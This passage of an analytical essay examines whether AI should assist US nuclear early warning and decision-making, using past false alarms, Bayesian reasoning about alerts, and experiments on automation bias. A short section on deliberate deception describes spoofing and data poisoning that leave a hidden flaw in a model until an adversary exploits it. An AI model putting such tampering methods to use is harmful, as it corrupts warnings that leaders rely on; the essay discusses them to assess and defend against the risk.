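The second trend is confusion. During the Cold War the United States planned around one main nuclear rival. It now faces two, Russia and a rapidly arming China, as well as North Korea, and these states may help each other or take advantage of each other's wars. North Korea and Iran have already helped Russia in Ukraine. If China moved against Taiwan while American forces were busy in Europe, a President would have to follow two wars, consult two sets of allies, and work out whether the adversaries were acting together, while those adversaries spread disinformation. The President might have hours or days to decide, but might also receive far too many conflicting reports.

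Williams's third trend is that the command system is becoming easier to attack through space and computer networks. She cites a Nuclear Threat Initiative study, which found that nearly 90 percent of US nuclear weapons systems will get new digital components. The FBI has warned that China has placed software in American infrastructure and could use it to do physical damage. Russia appears to be developing a nuclear weapon for use in orbit. Hays quotes General John Hyten, a former STRATCOM commander, calling the missile-warning satellites "big, fat, juicy targets".

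This last trend weakens the first. The same satellites often support both regional and nuclear operations. Hays points out that the hardened satellites meant to carry nuclear orders mostly carry ordinary military traffic. An adversary might attack them just to win a regional war, and American officers could mistake this for the start of an attack on the homeland. A regional war could then once again leave a President little time to decide.

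### Does the evidence support her?

Nobody can measure the likelihood of wars that have not happened, so the evidence is mostly expert judgement. Williams quotes the Congressional Research Service, which wrote in 2024 that prompt launch options "may no longer dominate" American nuclear war plans. Those plans are secret, and the analysts inferred this from unclassified reports that planners had added more measured and delayed options since the Cold War. The quotation shows that a President probably has alternatives to a quick launch, but it supports her argument less than it seems to because it doesn't cover what Russia or China is likely to do.

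Chambers and colleagues support her more directly. Among the extreme cases in which a President might consider using nuclear weapons quickly, they thought the most likely was a response to an adversary's nuclear use in a regional conflict and the least likely was an attempt to disarm the United States. They wrote in 2019, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but Colby expressed a similar view in 2026. The Atlantic Council also wants a command system that copes better with limited nuclear use by China or Russia. These judgements all come from the same fairly small community of American specialists, but their agreement is still some evidence.

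However, a regional war wouldn't necessarily give a President plenty of time, and taking too long could be as serious a mistake as acting too soon. Chambers and colleagues expect pressure to respond within hours or a few days, before the adversary strikes again, its troops dig in or the allies lose their resolve. An adversary might even use a nuclear weapon because it expected Washington to hesitate.

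North Korea is a harder case for Williams's argument. If American intelligence concluded that North Korea was about to fire nuclear missiles, a President might consider destroying them first, which is a form of damage limitation. According to Chambers and colleagues, the time available could be minutes or hours. Although the war would be regional and North Korea would be far too weak to disarm the United States, the deadline could still be about as short as the one in Blair's schedule. The President would also have to rely on a judgement about what another government was about to do, with no equivalent of a radar track to support it.

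Chinese leaders may also face a short deadline. The Pentagon's recent annual reports on China's military describe a move towards launch on warning, with new silos and early-warning satellites. If this is right, Chinese leaders might have only minutes to judge whether American missiles flying towards the mainland during a war over Taiwan were nuclear. This wouldn't directly reduce an American President's time, but a wrong guess could quickly turn a regional war into an attack on the United States.

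Newer weapons could also shorten the warning. Hays expects only minutes of warning for some hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre. Even on a long flight, a hypersonic glider stays lower than a ballistic warhead, so ground radars detect it later and have less time to confirm a satellite's report. Blair thought stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines would probably escape detection for their whole flight. Better software would not give a President more time if no sensor had detected the missile.

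Williams accepts part of this. She writes that an attack on the homeland remains possible over the next decade, and that a President should still be able to decide at short notice. The command system therefore has to work for both short and long decision times. Her argument is a good reason to stop treating the short decision time as the normal case, but it doesn't show that anyone can design the system without allowing for it.

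### How likely, and how bad?

The most likely scenario need not matter most. Chambers and colleagues called a disarming attack the least likely of their cases but the most consequential, because the country's existence would be at stake. If, purely for illustration, limited use were 50 times as likely as a mass attack, but a mass attack would kill 1,000 times as many people, the mass attack would account for 20 times as many expected deaths.

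The two scenarios are also connected, because a Russian leader who thought a mass exchange had become inevitable during a long nuclear war might decide to strike first. Hays's first-strike scenario begins with months of cyberattacks and a collapse of diplomacy in Europe. A President in such a crisis could have weeks to think about Russia's aims, question advisers and review the options before having seven minutes to decide. Those weeks might well matter more than adding two minutes to the final seven.

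The low likelihood of a mass attack also doesn't mean that preparing for one is a waste. The attack may be unlikely partly because the United States is ready to respond to it. Supporters of prompt launch make this argument, and it would be difficult to disprove without giving up that readiness and seeing whether an attack followed.

But expected deaths are a poor measure of what a few extra minutes are worth. The strongest reason to want more time is that the warning might be false, in which case the extra minutes could prevent a nuclear war. In a real mass attack, they would not stop any warheads. The President would be deciding how to retaliate, and could still do that later with submarines if the command links survived. Software that speeds up the warning therefore helps only if people use the extra minutes to check whether the warning is false.

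## Can AI tell a real attack from a false alarm?

American and Soviet officers have both had to check a warning like this with little time. In the two best-known cases, from 1979 and 1983, people caught the mistake in quite different ways, one of which would probably be much easier for software than the other.

### The simulated attack of 1979

At about 3 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD in Colorado showed a Soviet missile attack on the United States. UPI (2019) puts the number of missiles shown in the hundreds, and the National Security Archive puts it at 1,400. The same information appeared at the Pentagon's command center and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), STRATCOM's predecessor, in Omaha. NORAD had been testing its computers with software designed to simulate a mass Soviet attack, and the simulated data had reached the live warning display.

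Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and people still call the incident the training-tape alarm. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the tape story a distortion and notes that NORAD could never reproduce the exact failure. GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that test data had accidentally gone into the online warning computers. NORAD then got a separate $16 million test site so that engineers would no longer try out software on the live system.

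The military started to react before anyone knew what had happened. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the President's flying command post took off without him. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Six minutes later, satellite data had still not confirmed any missiles, and leaders decided not to retaliate.

(A famous story about a phone call may or may not belong to that night. Robert Gates, later the Secretary of Defense, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was a minute away from calling Carter when he heard that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places the call in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to another false alarm on 3 June 1980.)

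The fault was in the computers that collected and displayed the data. Officers could still check the satellites and radars, which were detecting nothing, and this showed that the alarm was a mistake.

Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI would have done worse, because one assigned to combine all the early-warning data and decide whether an attack was under way would almost certainly have mistaken this false alarm for a real attack. A realistic training tape supplies all the sensor data a real attack would produce, so only someone who can look beyond those data can tell that it is a test.

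Whether Lin is right about 1979 depends on where the AI gets its data. An AI with its own lines to the satellites could have reported within seconds that they were detecting no launches, but one that relied on merged and cleaned data from NORAD's computers would have received data showing a complete and convincing attack. The second arrangement is quite likely, because merging data is one of the main jobs that advocates want AI to do. And if a test fed simulated data into every channel, as Lin supposes, more sensor data would not help. To identify the false alarm, someone would have to know that a test was scheduled, or telephone somebody who did.

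No country has ever launched a mass nuclear attack, so engineers would have to train a model to recognize one largely from simulations. A simulation caused the 1979 false alarm, and a model trained on similar ones could easily have mistaken it for a real attack.

The false alarms of June 1980 would have been much easier for software to catch. Hart and Goldwater's *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) explains that NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending messages that normally reported zero missiles. A faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles on their way, then more eighteen seconds later, and bomber crews started their engines.

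Officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. A fairly simple program could make all three checks. NORAD later added programs of roughly this kind to make sure outgoing messages matched the data that went into them. It also installed a display of what it was sending to the other command posts, which it previously had no way to see.

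### Petrov's five missiles

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on watch in a bunker outside Moscow, assigned to alert the Soviet leadership to an American attack. The Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported with "highest" confidence that five American ICBMs were on their way. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes a siren and a large red screen that flashed "launch" and "missile strike". Petrov later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50, but he told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

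Petrov relied on two facts that were not in the satellite data. As Scharre told the story at the CSIS debate, Petrov wondered why there were only five missiles, since a surprise attack ought to be overwhelming. He also knew that the satellites were new and that new technology often breaks. Neither fact proved that the alarm was false. Petrov said he "had a funny feeling in my gut", and another sensible officer might have reported an attack.

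Scharre asked what an AI would have done in Petrov's place, and answered that it would have done whatever it was trained to do. This oversimplifies a little. One of Petrov's reasons for doubting the warning was that the satellite system had only just entered service, and engineers could easily program software to trust a new system less. His other reason is harder to program because it involves a view of how the United States would start a war. A current language model would very likely give this reason if asked, but that is weak evidence of good judgement, because Petrov's story appears many times in the sort of text that developers use for training, and the next false alarm will require different reasoning.

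Petrov's reasoning that a real attack would involve many missiles is also less reliable now. In 1983 it made little sense for the United States to attack with only five. Today Colby and Williams both worry more about a regional war in which someone uses a few nuclear weapons, and five missiles flying towards an American base in the Pacific would be plausible. A warning system that had learned to dismiss small attacks could dismiss the kind that American planners now consider most likely. Someone has to notice when changing threats make this kind of contextual knowledge out of date.

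### What is an alert worth?

Petrov's 50/50 was a guess. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives a way to work out how much an alert should change one's mind:

*Chance that an alert is real = (chance of attack × detection rate) ÷ [(chance of attack × detection rate) + (chance of no attack × false-alarm rate)]*

A sensor that sounds excellent can still produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an attack in any given hour is 1 in 10 million. A sensor detects 99% of attacks, and in hours without an attack it raises a false alarm 1 time in 100,000, or about once in eleven years. Over 10 billion hours, there would be 1,000 attacks. The sensor would produce 990 real alerts and about 100,000 false ones, so only about 1% of its alerts would be real.

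| Situation (invented numbers) | Chance of attack in the hour | Chance of a false alert in the hour | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor, calm period | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | About 1% |
| Two independent sensors that both alert | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 billion | About 99.9% |
| Two sensors with a shared software fault | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million | About 9% |
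| One sensor, crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | About 99% |
| One sensor, crisis that also causes false alarms | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 50% |

The second row shows why the United States wants two kinds of sensor to agree. If each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of raising a false alarm in a given hour, and they fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that both do so in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. An alert from both is then almost certainly real, even though an alert from only one is almost certainly false.

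All of this assumes that the two sensors fail independently. In the third row, a software fault makes both sensors raise a false alarm once in a million hours, or about once in 114 years, so engineers could run the system for their whole careers without seeing it. But the fault is 10,000 times more likely than two separate false alarms in the same hour, and it lowers the chance that an alert is real from 99.9% to about 9%. A single sensor with a tenth as many false alarms would do as well, so most of the benefit of having two is lost.

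A single AI model that reads every sensor could easily introduce a shared fault of this kind. Using a separate model for each sensor would be better, but the models would be less independent than they looked if engineers had trained them all on the same simulated attacks.

Real warning systems have produced far more doubtful reports than the invented sensor. Hart and Goldwater count 78 conferences to evaluate possible threats to North America in 1979, roughly one every five days, and another 69 in the first half of 1980. Four times between October 1979 and June 1980, officers went on to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in more senior people. The test data and the faulty chip caused two of these. According to the National Security Archive, another occurred when a radar in Oregon picked up part of an old rocket falling out of orbit and registered it as a missile from a submarine.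 The remaining one followed a Soviet training launch whose early path suggested that the missile might come down in the United States. By the time of the senators' report, nobody had ever convened the final stage, a "missile attack conference", which includes the President.

These counts are not directly comparable with the false-alarm rate in the example, because officers can call a conference about something they already suspect is harmless. They do show that much of a warning system's work is dismissing harmless events, and that people have done much of the dismissing.

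### The same alert in a crisis

In the fourth row of the table, the sensor is as good as before, but the chance of an attack in any hour is now 1 in 1,000. An alert that was about 1% likely to be real is now 99% likely to be. Officers are therefore right to consider politics when they judge a warning, and it would be foolish to leave the confidence level at which software reports an attack unchanged for years.

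But a crisis also makes false alarms more likely. Both sides may hold exercises, move their forces or interfere with each other's satellites, and some of this activity will look like preparation for an attack. If the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the same alert is only 50% likely to be real. Nobody knows the true rate for a severe nuclear crisis, because there have been so few. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive discusses, pointed out that the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension.

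The AI could read news and intelligence reports and adjust its own estimate of the danger. This could make its answers more accurate, but it would also make them harder to use. If the display showed a 99% chance of attack that already accounted for the crisis, a President who also knew about the crisis might think the figure came from the sensors alone and become even more certain, counting the same tension twice. The display would have to show what the sensors detected separately from the software's assumptions about politics. An adversary's disinformation could also affect the missile warning, because the AI would be using news and intelligence reports to produce it.

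A false alarm in one country can raise the other country's estimate of the chance of attack, which by Bayes' rule makes the other country's own next false alarm more believable. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter after the 1979 alarm that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and respond with one of their own, setting off a chain reaction, and an official would not rule it out. If both sides used faster software, there would be less time for someone to call and ask what was happening.

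### Scharre's case against relying on AI

At the CSIS debate in January 2025, Scharre argued that AI would fail in a nuclear crisis even if it had worked well for years. No training data exist for nuclear war, he said, so an AI system would have to work outside its training when it mattered most, and its good peacetime record might persuade people to trust it. Developers can test a self-driving car on the same roads where it will later operate, and they have had accidents along the way, but he said nobody can develop a nuclear warning system like that.

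Mineiro agreed that training data are limited, and she wanted people to vet the software as thoroughly as possible before any crisis.

Scharre is right that there is little data on nuclear attacks, but there is a good deal on missile launches. Countries test missiles, and Hart and Goldwater describe satellites comparing each new heat source with those of earlier Soviet missiles. There are also many examples of events that turned out to be harmless. A model could learn from these records to tell a rocket from a fire, but not to tell an attack from an unauthorised launch, or to predict how the warning network behaves after an enemy has destroyed part of it. Lin similarly thinks AI is less risky where people can check its output against a "clear ground truth", and poorly suited to tasks like judging intent.

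Scharre also said that being right 80 or 90 percent of the time might be fine in other fields, such as reading X-rays, but not for nuclear weapons. Bayes' rule shows that even much higher accuracy may not be enough. The sensor in the example stays silent in 99.999% of the hours without an attack, yet about 99 of every 100 alerts it gives in a calm period are false.

Unfamiliar events can also cause older software to fail. In 1960, a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and the system reported a missile attack, but people quickly realised that the report was false. Horowitz and colleagues recount that in 2007 a fault in conventional software caused eight F-22 fighters to lose their navigation and some of their communications when they crossed the international date line. The fair comparison for a new AI system is therefore with older software and people who know that this software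 has blind spots. If the AI replaced only the software, it might well be an improvement.

### Could a test show that AI copes with the unexpected?

Scharre made the broader claim that AI systems are "terrible at adapting to novelty" while people can respond flexibly. He also said at the debate that the technology was moving very quickly, so his claim needs checking against newer models. One way to check it is with a test like ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar, game-like puzzles that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error.

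Even a perfect score in these games would be limited evidence of how well an AI would work in a missile warning system. A player can try a move, see what happens and try something else. A warning officer with a strange signal can wait for more data or ask questions, but can't restart the crisis after a wrong answer. The puzzles' designers can also score the result because they know the solutions, but nobody can score a judgement about what an adversary intended in a war that never happened.

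The score would apply to one model in one set-up, but the military would use another. It would probably also use a different kind of model for much of the work, since a program that classifies infrared images has little in common with one that plays puzzle games.

False alarms must be so rare that it would take decades of operation to confirm that a system meets the standard. To be 95% confident that it raises no more than one false alarm in 100,000 hours, engineers would need to see it run for about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without any. To show with the same confidence that a shared fault occurs no more than once in a million hours, they would need about 340 years. Replaying old sensor data saves time and is well worth doing, but the archive contains only the surprises that have already happened. Even a few thousand test cases fall far short of this level of assurance.

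### Deliberate deception

An adversary might deliberately try to fool an AI warning system. Scharre warned of two kinds of attack. Spoofing gives a model false input that it will misread, and data poisoning tampers with the examples it learns from so that it learns something wrong. Horowitz and colleagues note that spoofed data can lead a neural network to a wrong answer with high confidence, and in 2019 they knew of no complete solution. Scharre added that a poisoned model can appear to work normally until an adversary exploits the hidden flaw. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* lists distorted early-warning analysis among the possible results, and adds that large models are so opaque that the tampering could spread unnoticed.

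None of these sources gives an example of anyone doing this to a nuclear warning system. It would probably be hard, since the most important networks are closed and their data are secret. Software that summarises news and other open sources would be a much easier target.

If Russia made the United States believe that Russian missiles were on their way, it would be inviting a nuclear strike on itself. A third party might have less to lose. A state that really was planning an attack would do better to hide the launch or to cause so many false alarms that officers stopped believing the system. Hart and Goldwater had a similar worry. They thought the officers had handled the false data of June 1980 well, but asked whether they could have dealt with a real attack that followed it.

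Deception also makes these estimates less reliable. The table assumes that the shared fault happens at random, once in a million hours. At that rate, in a crisis with a 1-in-1,000 chance of attack, an alert from both sensors would still be about 99.9% likely to be real. But an adversary who could trigger the fault would probably do so during a crisis. A long record of reliable service would then be of little help in judging whether an alert was real.

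### Using AI to check the warning

The best reply to Scharre is that AI, though it could cause mistakes, could also help people find them. Lin thinks it could help resolve conflicting signals faster, though in some circumstances it could also make false indications of attack more likely. In November 1979, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, it took six minutes for the lack of satellite confirmation to show that the alarm was false. A President who wanted to launch on warning might have only about seven minutes to decide. A program that continuously compared NORAD's display with the data coming directly from the sensors could have reported the conflict almost immediately.

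AI might be more useful for suggesting innocent explanations for an alert. The usual account of Petrov's alarm is that the satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for the heat of rocket engines. Even without machine learning, software could have checked the angle of the sun, looked for similar reflections in older data and given Petrov a specific reason to doubt the alert. That would have been better than a gut feeling, and his superiors could have examined it.

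How the software reports a conflict between sources matters a great deal. It could tell officers that the display shows 1,400 missiles and the satellites show none, so they know where to look for the fault. Or it could weigh the two sources itself and report a 30% chance of attack. That number would hide the conflict, and nobody would know if the weighting was wrong. Lin argues that AI is less risky when people can separate it from the rest of the system and carry on without it. For missile warning, this would mean keeping the direct lines from the sensors and adding the AI alongside them.

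The senators applied similar reasoning to people, recommending that the officers who decide whether the country is under attack remain separate from those who respond to it. GAO, however, complained in 1985 that NORAD's computers and those of other commands did not process data identically. That complaint is fair if the differences are accidental and cause confusion. But SAC could check NORAD's messages against submarine-missile data that it had received and processed separately, which a single standard system would have prevented.

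Software that is good at identifying false alarms could also dismiss a real attack as one, because there will nearly always be an exercise, a software update or an odd reflection that might account for a strange signal. Letting the AI attach reasons for doubt to an alert would be safer than letting it cancel the alert. How much doubt a country can tolerate also depends on its forces. The United States could still retaliate with submarines after wrongly dismissing a warning, provided its command links survived, but a country that kept most of its weapons in a few known places might lose them.

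After the false alarms of June 1980, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown told President Carter that an unrelated malfunction might well cause another. GAO found in 1985 that false reports were still occurring. Brown trusted "human safeguards", meaning the people who read the data, to prevent anything irreversible. They did so in 1979 and 1980, but they had a second way to find out what the sensors had detected. Lin describes a system in which AI handles everything from the satellite data to a confident recommendation for the national leader. A human would still make the decision but would have no other information to check the recommendation against.

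## How do people treat machine advice under pressure?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin accepts that a leader who could not check an AI's recommendation would still technically be a human in the loop. But he finds this "hardly reassuring", partly because people tend to defer too much to computers.

That leader could make either of two mistakes. One is automation bias, which means deferring to a machine when other evidence should count against it. A leader who accepts every software recommendation has in effect handed over the decision. The other is algorithm aversion, which means ignoring a machine that is right, and it might lead the leader to dismiss a correct assessment that an alarm is false.

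A leader's scepticism about machine advice helps only if the leader has some idea of when the machine is wrong. Suppose software answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90 times in 100. A leader who always accepts the answer is right 90 times, while one who has no other information and overrules it 20 times, in effect at random, is right only 74 times (72 of the 80 accepted answers and 2 of the 20 overruled ones). Retaliating against an attack that isn't happening would be far worse than waiting, however, so a leader might sensibly refuse to act on a recommendation that is right 90% of the time, though in that case the recommendation hasn't helped much.

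### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, crews of the US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, one of them a British Tornado, and killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe a chain of human and machine failures. Patriot's software made mistakes in telling friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles, and the military's established practice was to default to the automated settings.

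At the CSIS debate, Scharre used this case to argue that keeping a human in the loop is not enough. He said the crews were nominally in control but did not understand the system, so in practice the machine was in control.

The case is about procedure as well as gullible crews. If a unit's normal practice is to go along with the automation, an operator who does so is following procedure, and testing that operator for bias would not reveal the problem. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) similarly warn that procedures could call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, which would do harm even if no individual operator was biased.

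A Patriot crew has to decide quickly about an object that may be about to hit them, while a President would have minutes and perhaps advisers. The crew's situation is closer to that of the warning officers, who have about three minutes on Blair's schedule to report how confident they are that an attack is under way, and the President depends on that report.

### Experiments with right and wrong advice

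Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, based on features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and only 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds, after answering, they received a suggestion described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters decided at random whether the suggestion was right.

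People changed their answers 23% of the time. With an AI adviser, the rate was about 20% among people with the least knowledge of and experience with AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to rely on it too much.

These rates are weaker evidence of automation bias than they seem, because changing an answer is only a mistake if the suggestion is wrong. Someone who rarely changes their answer might be resisting bad advice or missing good advice. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure. People changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but one of the identifying features could also be completely hidden in those rounds, which is a good reason to rely on advice.

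Kahn and colleagues measured mistakes directly by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had been to university, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer for themselves. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the rounds with an AI adviser, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group.

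Those percentages include the rounds in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues also analyzed only the rounds with wrong advice, adjusting for differences such as practice scores. They estimated that cadets changed their answers to follow the wrong advice 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), compared with 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%).

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this is poor evidence that under-trust is much more common than over-trust, because the figure appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. Four of the nine experimental conditions used an AI adviser, so 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each should have produced about 524 rounds with AI advice. The comparison includes 516, so it seems to have excluded few, if any, of the rounds in which the AI and the cadet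 agreed. A cadet who was already right and kept the answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected correct advice. The reported rates at which wrong advice misled participants are probably too low for the same reason, since an AI that agreed with someone's wrong answer could not mislead them into changing it.

The experiments may also understate automation bias because every participant gave their own answer before seeing the advice. A warning officer would often see the software's conclusion first.

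The cadet study also could not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine has raised no alarm. These errors matter a great deal for software that filters information. The invented sensor in the previous section could encourage both kinds of mistake, because its silence is almost always right and its alerts in a calm period are almost always false. Officers would learn to trust the silence and dismiss the alerts. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

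### When people distrust the machine

In 1988, the warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own mistaken judgement. Telling crews to trust their machines less might have prevented the Patriot shootdowns, but it would have been the wrong advice for the crew of the Vincennes.

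*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a tabletop exercise about nuclear decisions. The project, for the Institute for Security and Technology, brought together AI researchers and senior officials from the State Department, the Pentagon and the White House science office. Players acted as national security advisers to a leader during a crisis among four fictional countries. In successive rounds, they considered whether to add AI to their nuclear command system, responded to an adversary doing the same, and dealt with merged data, an AI decision aid, attacks on that aid, and targeting software.

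The players had more confidence in human sources than in machines. Wehsener and colleagues did not measure the size of this difference and suggested that others study it. The players had few objections to a program for reducing casualties, but one that analysed the risk of escalation was far more controversial. Some players were willing to leave the AI running during the crisis to see how well it performed, but not to use it.

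The exercise can't show that the players were wrong to be suspicious. The systems were fictional, the players complained about the lack of proper accuracy statistics, and some of the AI researchers questioned whether the systems were realistic. The crisis was also invented, so there was no right answer to compare the machine's advice with. Some players observed that leaders have learned how much to doubt a human source but have no similar sense for an algorithm. Others suspected that people overestimate how accurate human intelligence is.

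The officials tended to distrust systems that were hard to understand, but Wehsener and colleagues think greater familiarity might overcome this distrust. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, however, people with moderate experience of AI changed their answers most often. An official who distrusts AI today might trust it too much after a year of using it successfully for routine work.

Neither the survey nor the exercise put anyone in the President's position of having to choose from prepared options with very little time to read them. The first or most prominent option might well have an advantage in that situation, but these experiments did not test for one.

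### Do explanations help?

A user can ask a language model why it reached its conclusion, but Scharre pointed out at the CSIS debate that the reasons it gives may not be what produced the answer. People also explain their actions without really knowing why they acted. Researchers in explainable AI try to find out which parts of a model produced a given output. Scharre said that real success at this would be a "gamechanger" but was still a long way off.

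Players in the tabletop exercise used "explainability" to mean different things. Policymakers often meant that an expert could tell them how a model had reached its conclusion, while AI researchers meant technical methods for making the model easier to inspect. An official who hears that a warning system is explainable might therefore expect someone on the call to be able to explain the warning, when the term means only that engineers have a way to study the model.

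Explanations can also increase over-trust. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. Many of the people on a nuclear conference call might fit that description.

Advisers on the call probably need evidence for the conclusion more than an explanation of how the model works. If the software reports that an attack is likely because three missile units have left their bases, someone can ask an analyst whether the units have left and whether they leave every October. Those checks are useful even if the stated reason isn't what produced the forecast. But if a quirk in the data produced the forecast, the advisers could confirm that the units had moved and wrongly conclude that the forecast was sound.

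Lin adds that machine learning finds correlations and cannot explain causes without other techniques. A model might correctly find that crises tend to get worse after missile launchers disperse, but a President could not tell from that finding whether a particular adversary was preparing to attack or was afraid of being attacked.

### Who answers for a bad input?

Mineiro said at the debate that it is always clear who has the authority to use nuclear weapons. But she conceded that one could not always trace who was responsible for a mistake in information AI had helped supply.

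Suppose a President acts on a summary that omitted a routine October exercise. The President is responsible for the decision but had no way of knowing what the summary left out. The fault might lie with the engineers who trained the model, the officer who approved it for this use, or the analyst who passed the summary on without reading the original reports. *AI In The Line Of Fire*, an essay about AI and nuclear targeting, also raises the possibility that the AI system itself should be responsible. Making the system responsible seems like a mistake, because courts-martial and elections can't hold software accountable.

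Erskine and Miller (2026) argue in *Computer says, “war”* that people increasingly see AI as human and may imagine that it can take responsibility for its recommendations. Leaders might find this idea attractive because it could let them "off the moral hook" for decisions to go to war. They could also become more willing to defer to the software if they mistake its fluent text for careful judgement.

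Tracing an error helps prevent the next one as well as assign blame. Engineers could replace the faulty chip that caused the false alarms of June 1980, but nobody can correct a misleading summary without knowing what caused it. Commands could save the original reports, the version of the model and a list of what the model left out, so that investigators could run the case again. These records would be well worth keeping, though they wouldn't help a President during the crisis.

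Fear of blame may also affect how officers treat advice. An officer who wrongly overrules the software has made a conspicuous personal mistake, while one who follows bad advice can blame the software. Commanders who want officers to use their own judgement would probably have to protect those who overrule the software for good reasons but turn out to be wrong.

### What might help?

An audience member at the debate asked Mineiro how to counter automation bias when people are uncertain and short of time. She said she had no easy answer and called for more resources and study.

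The most promising remedy is to give people another source of information, such as the direct lines from the sensors that would have exposed the false data in 1979. *AI In The Line Of Fire* recommends checking AI assessments against human intelligence. But checking another source takes time. Lin lists time for human review as one sign that an AI application is lower-risk, and launch on warning allows very little. Scharre compared the problem to expecting a driver going 70 miles an hour to notice in a split second that the self-driving software has failed, and to take over.

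Warning officers could also record their own reading of the sensor data before the software shows them its conclusion, as the participants in the aircraft experiments did. This would use some of their three minutes, and it would work only where there is little enough data for a person to read.

Displaying the software's uncertainty could mislead users if the display is wrong. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human or AI. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the experimenters had decided at random which suggestions were right, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one. The cadets couldn't have known this, so it was reasonable for them to believe the label.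 A warning officer would be just as likely to believe a reassuring label on a badly tested system.

Precise percentages can mislead in the same way. *AI In The Line Of Fire* opens with a fictional scene in which an AI advises a President to fire a tactical nuclear weapon as a demonstration, with "73.7% projected deterrence effectiveness". The advisers discuss doctrine and morality, but nobody asks where the number came from. It can't have been calculated from past demonstrations of this kind, because there have been none. It would be more honest to show that the system has no comparable cases, even if the advisers found that less helpful.

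The cadets' results offer some support for training, but the cadets also differed from the public in other ways. They averaged 77% in the practice rounds, against 52% for the public, and took the test three years later, when AI was much more familiar. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, though they acknowledge that they cannot prove training caused it. Training would also have to cover both kinds of mistake, because a course that taught only scepticism could produce more cases like the Vincennes. The President may be the hardest person to train, because nobody can order a President to practise.

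Another possibility, which none of these experiments tested, is to assign one adviser on the call to argue against the software's conclusion. An adviser who saw the same screen as everyone else could raise only general doubts, which would use up valuable time. With a separate line to the sensors or the intelligence analysts, the adviser might point out what the software had missed.

The technical players in the tabletop exercise preferred to treat an AI's suggestion as an idea that still needed checking. This approach makes sense when planners have days to examine a proposed target. It would be little help to a President with seven minutes to respond to a missile warning, unless someone had already checked the warning against a source the software had not processed.

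## Can AI predict how an adversary would respond?

Officers can check a missile warning against a second sensor, but no sensor can show how an adversary will respond to an American strike. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, argues that the Pentagon should use AI, including large language models, to estimate that response. Peters, who directs a national security center at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, agrees that a computer must never decide to use nuclear weapons. He wants commanders to treat the AI's forecast as one input among several.

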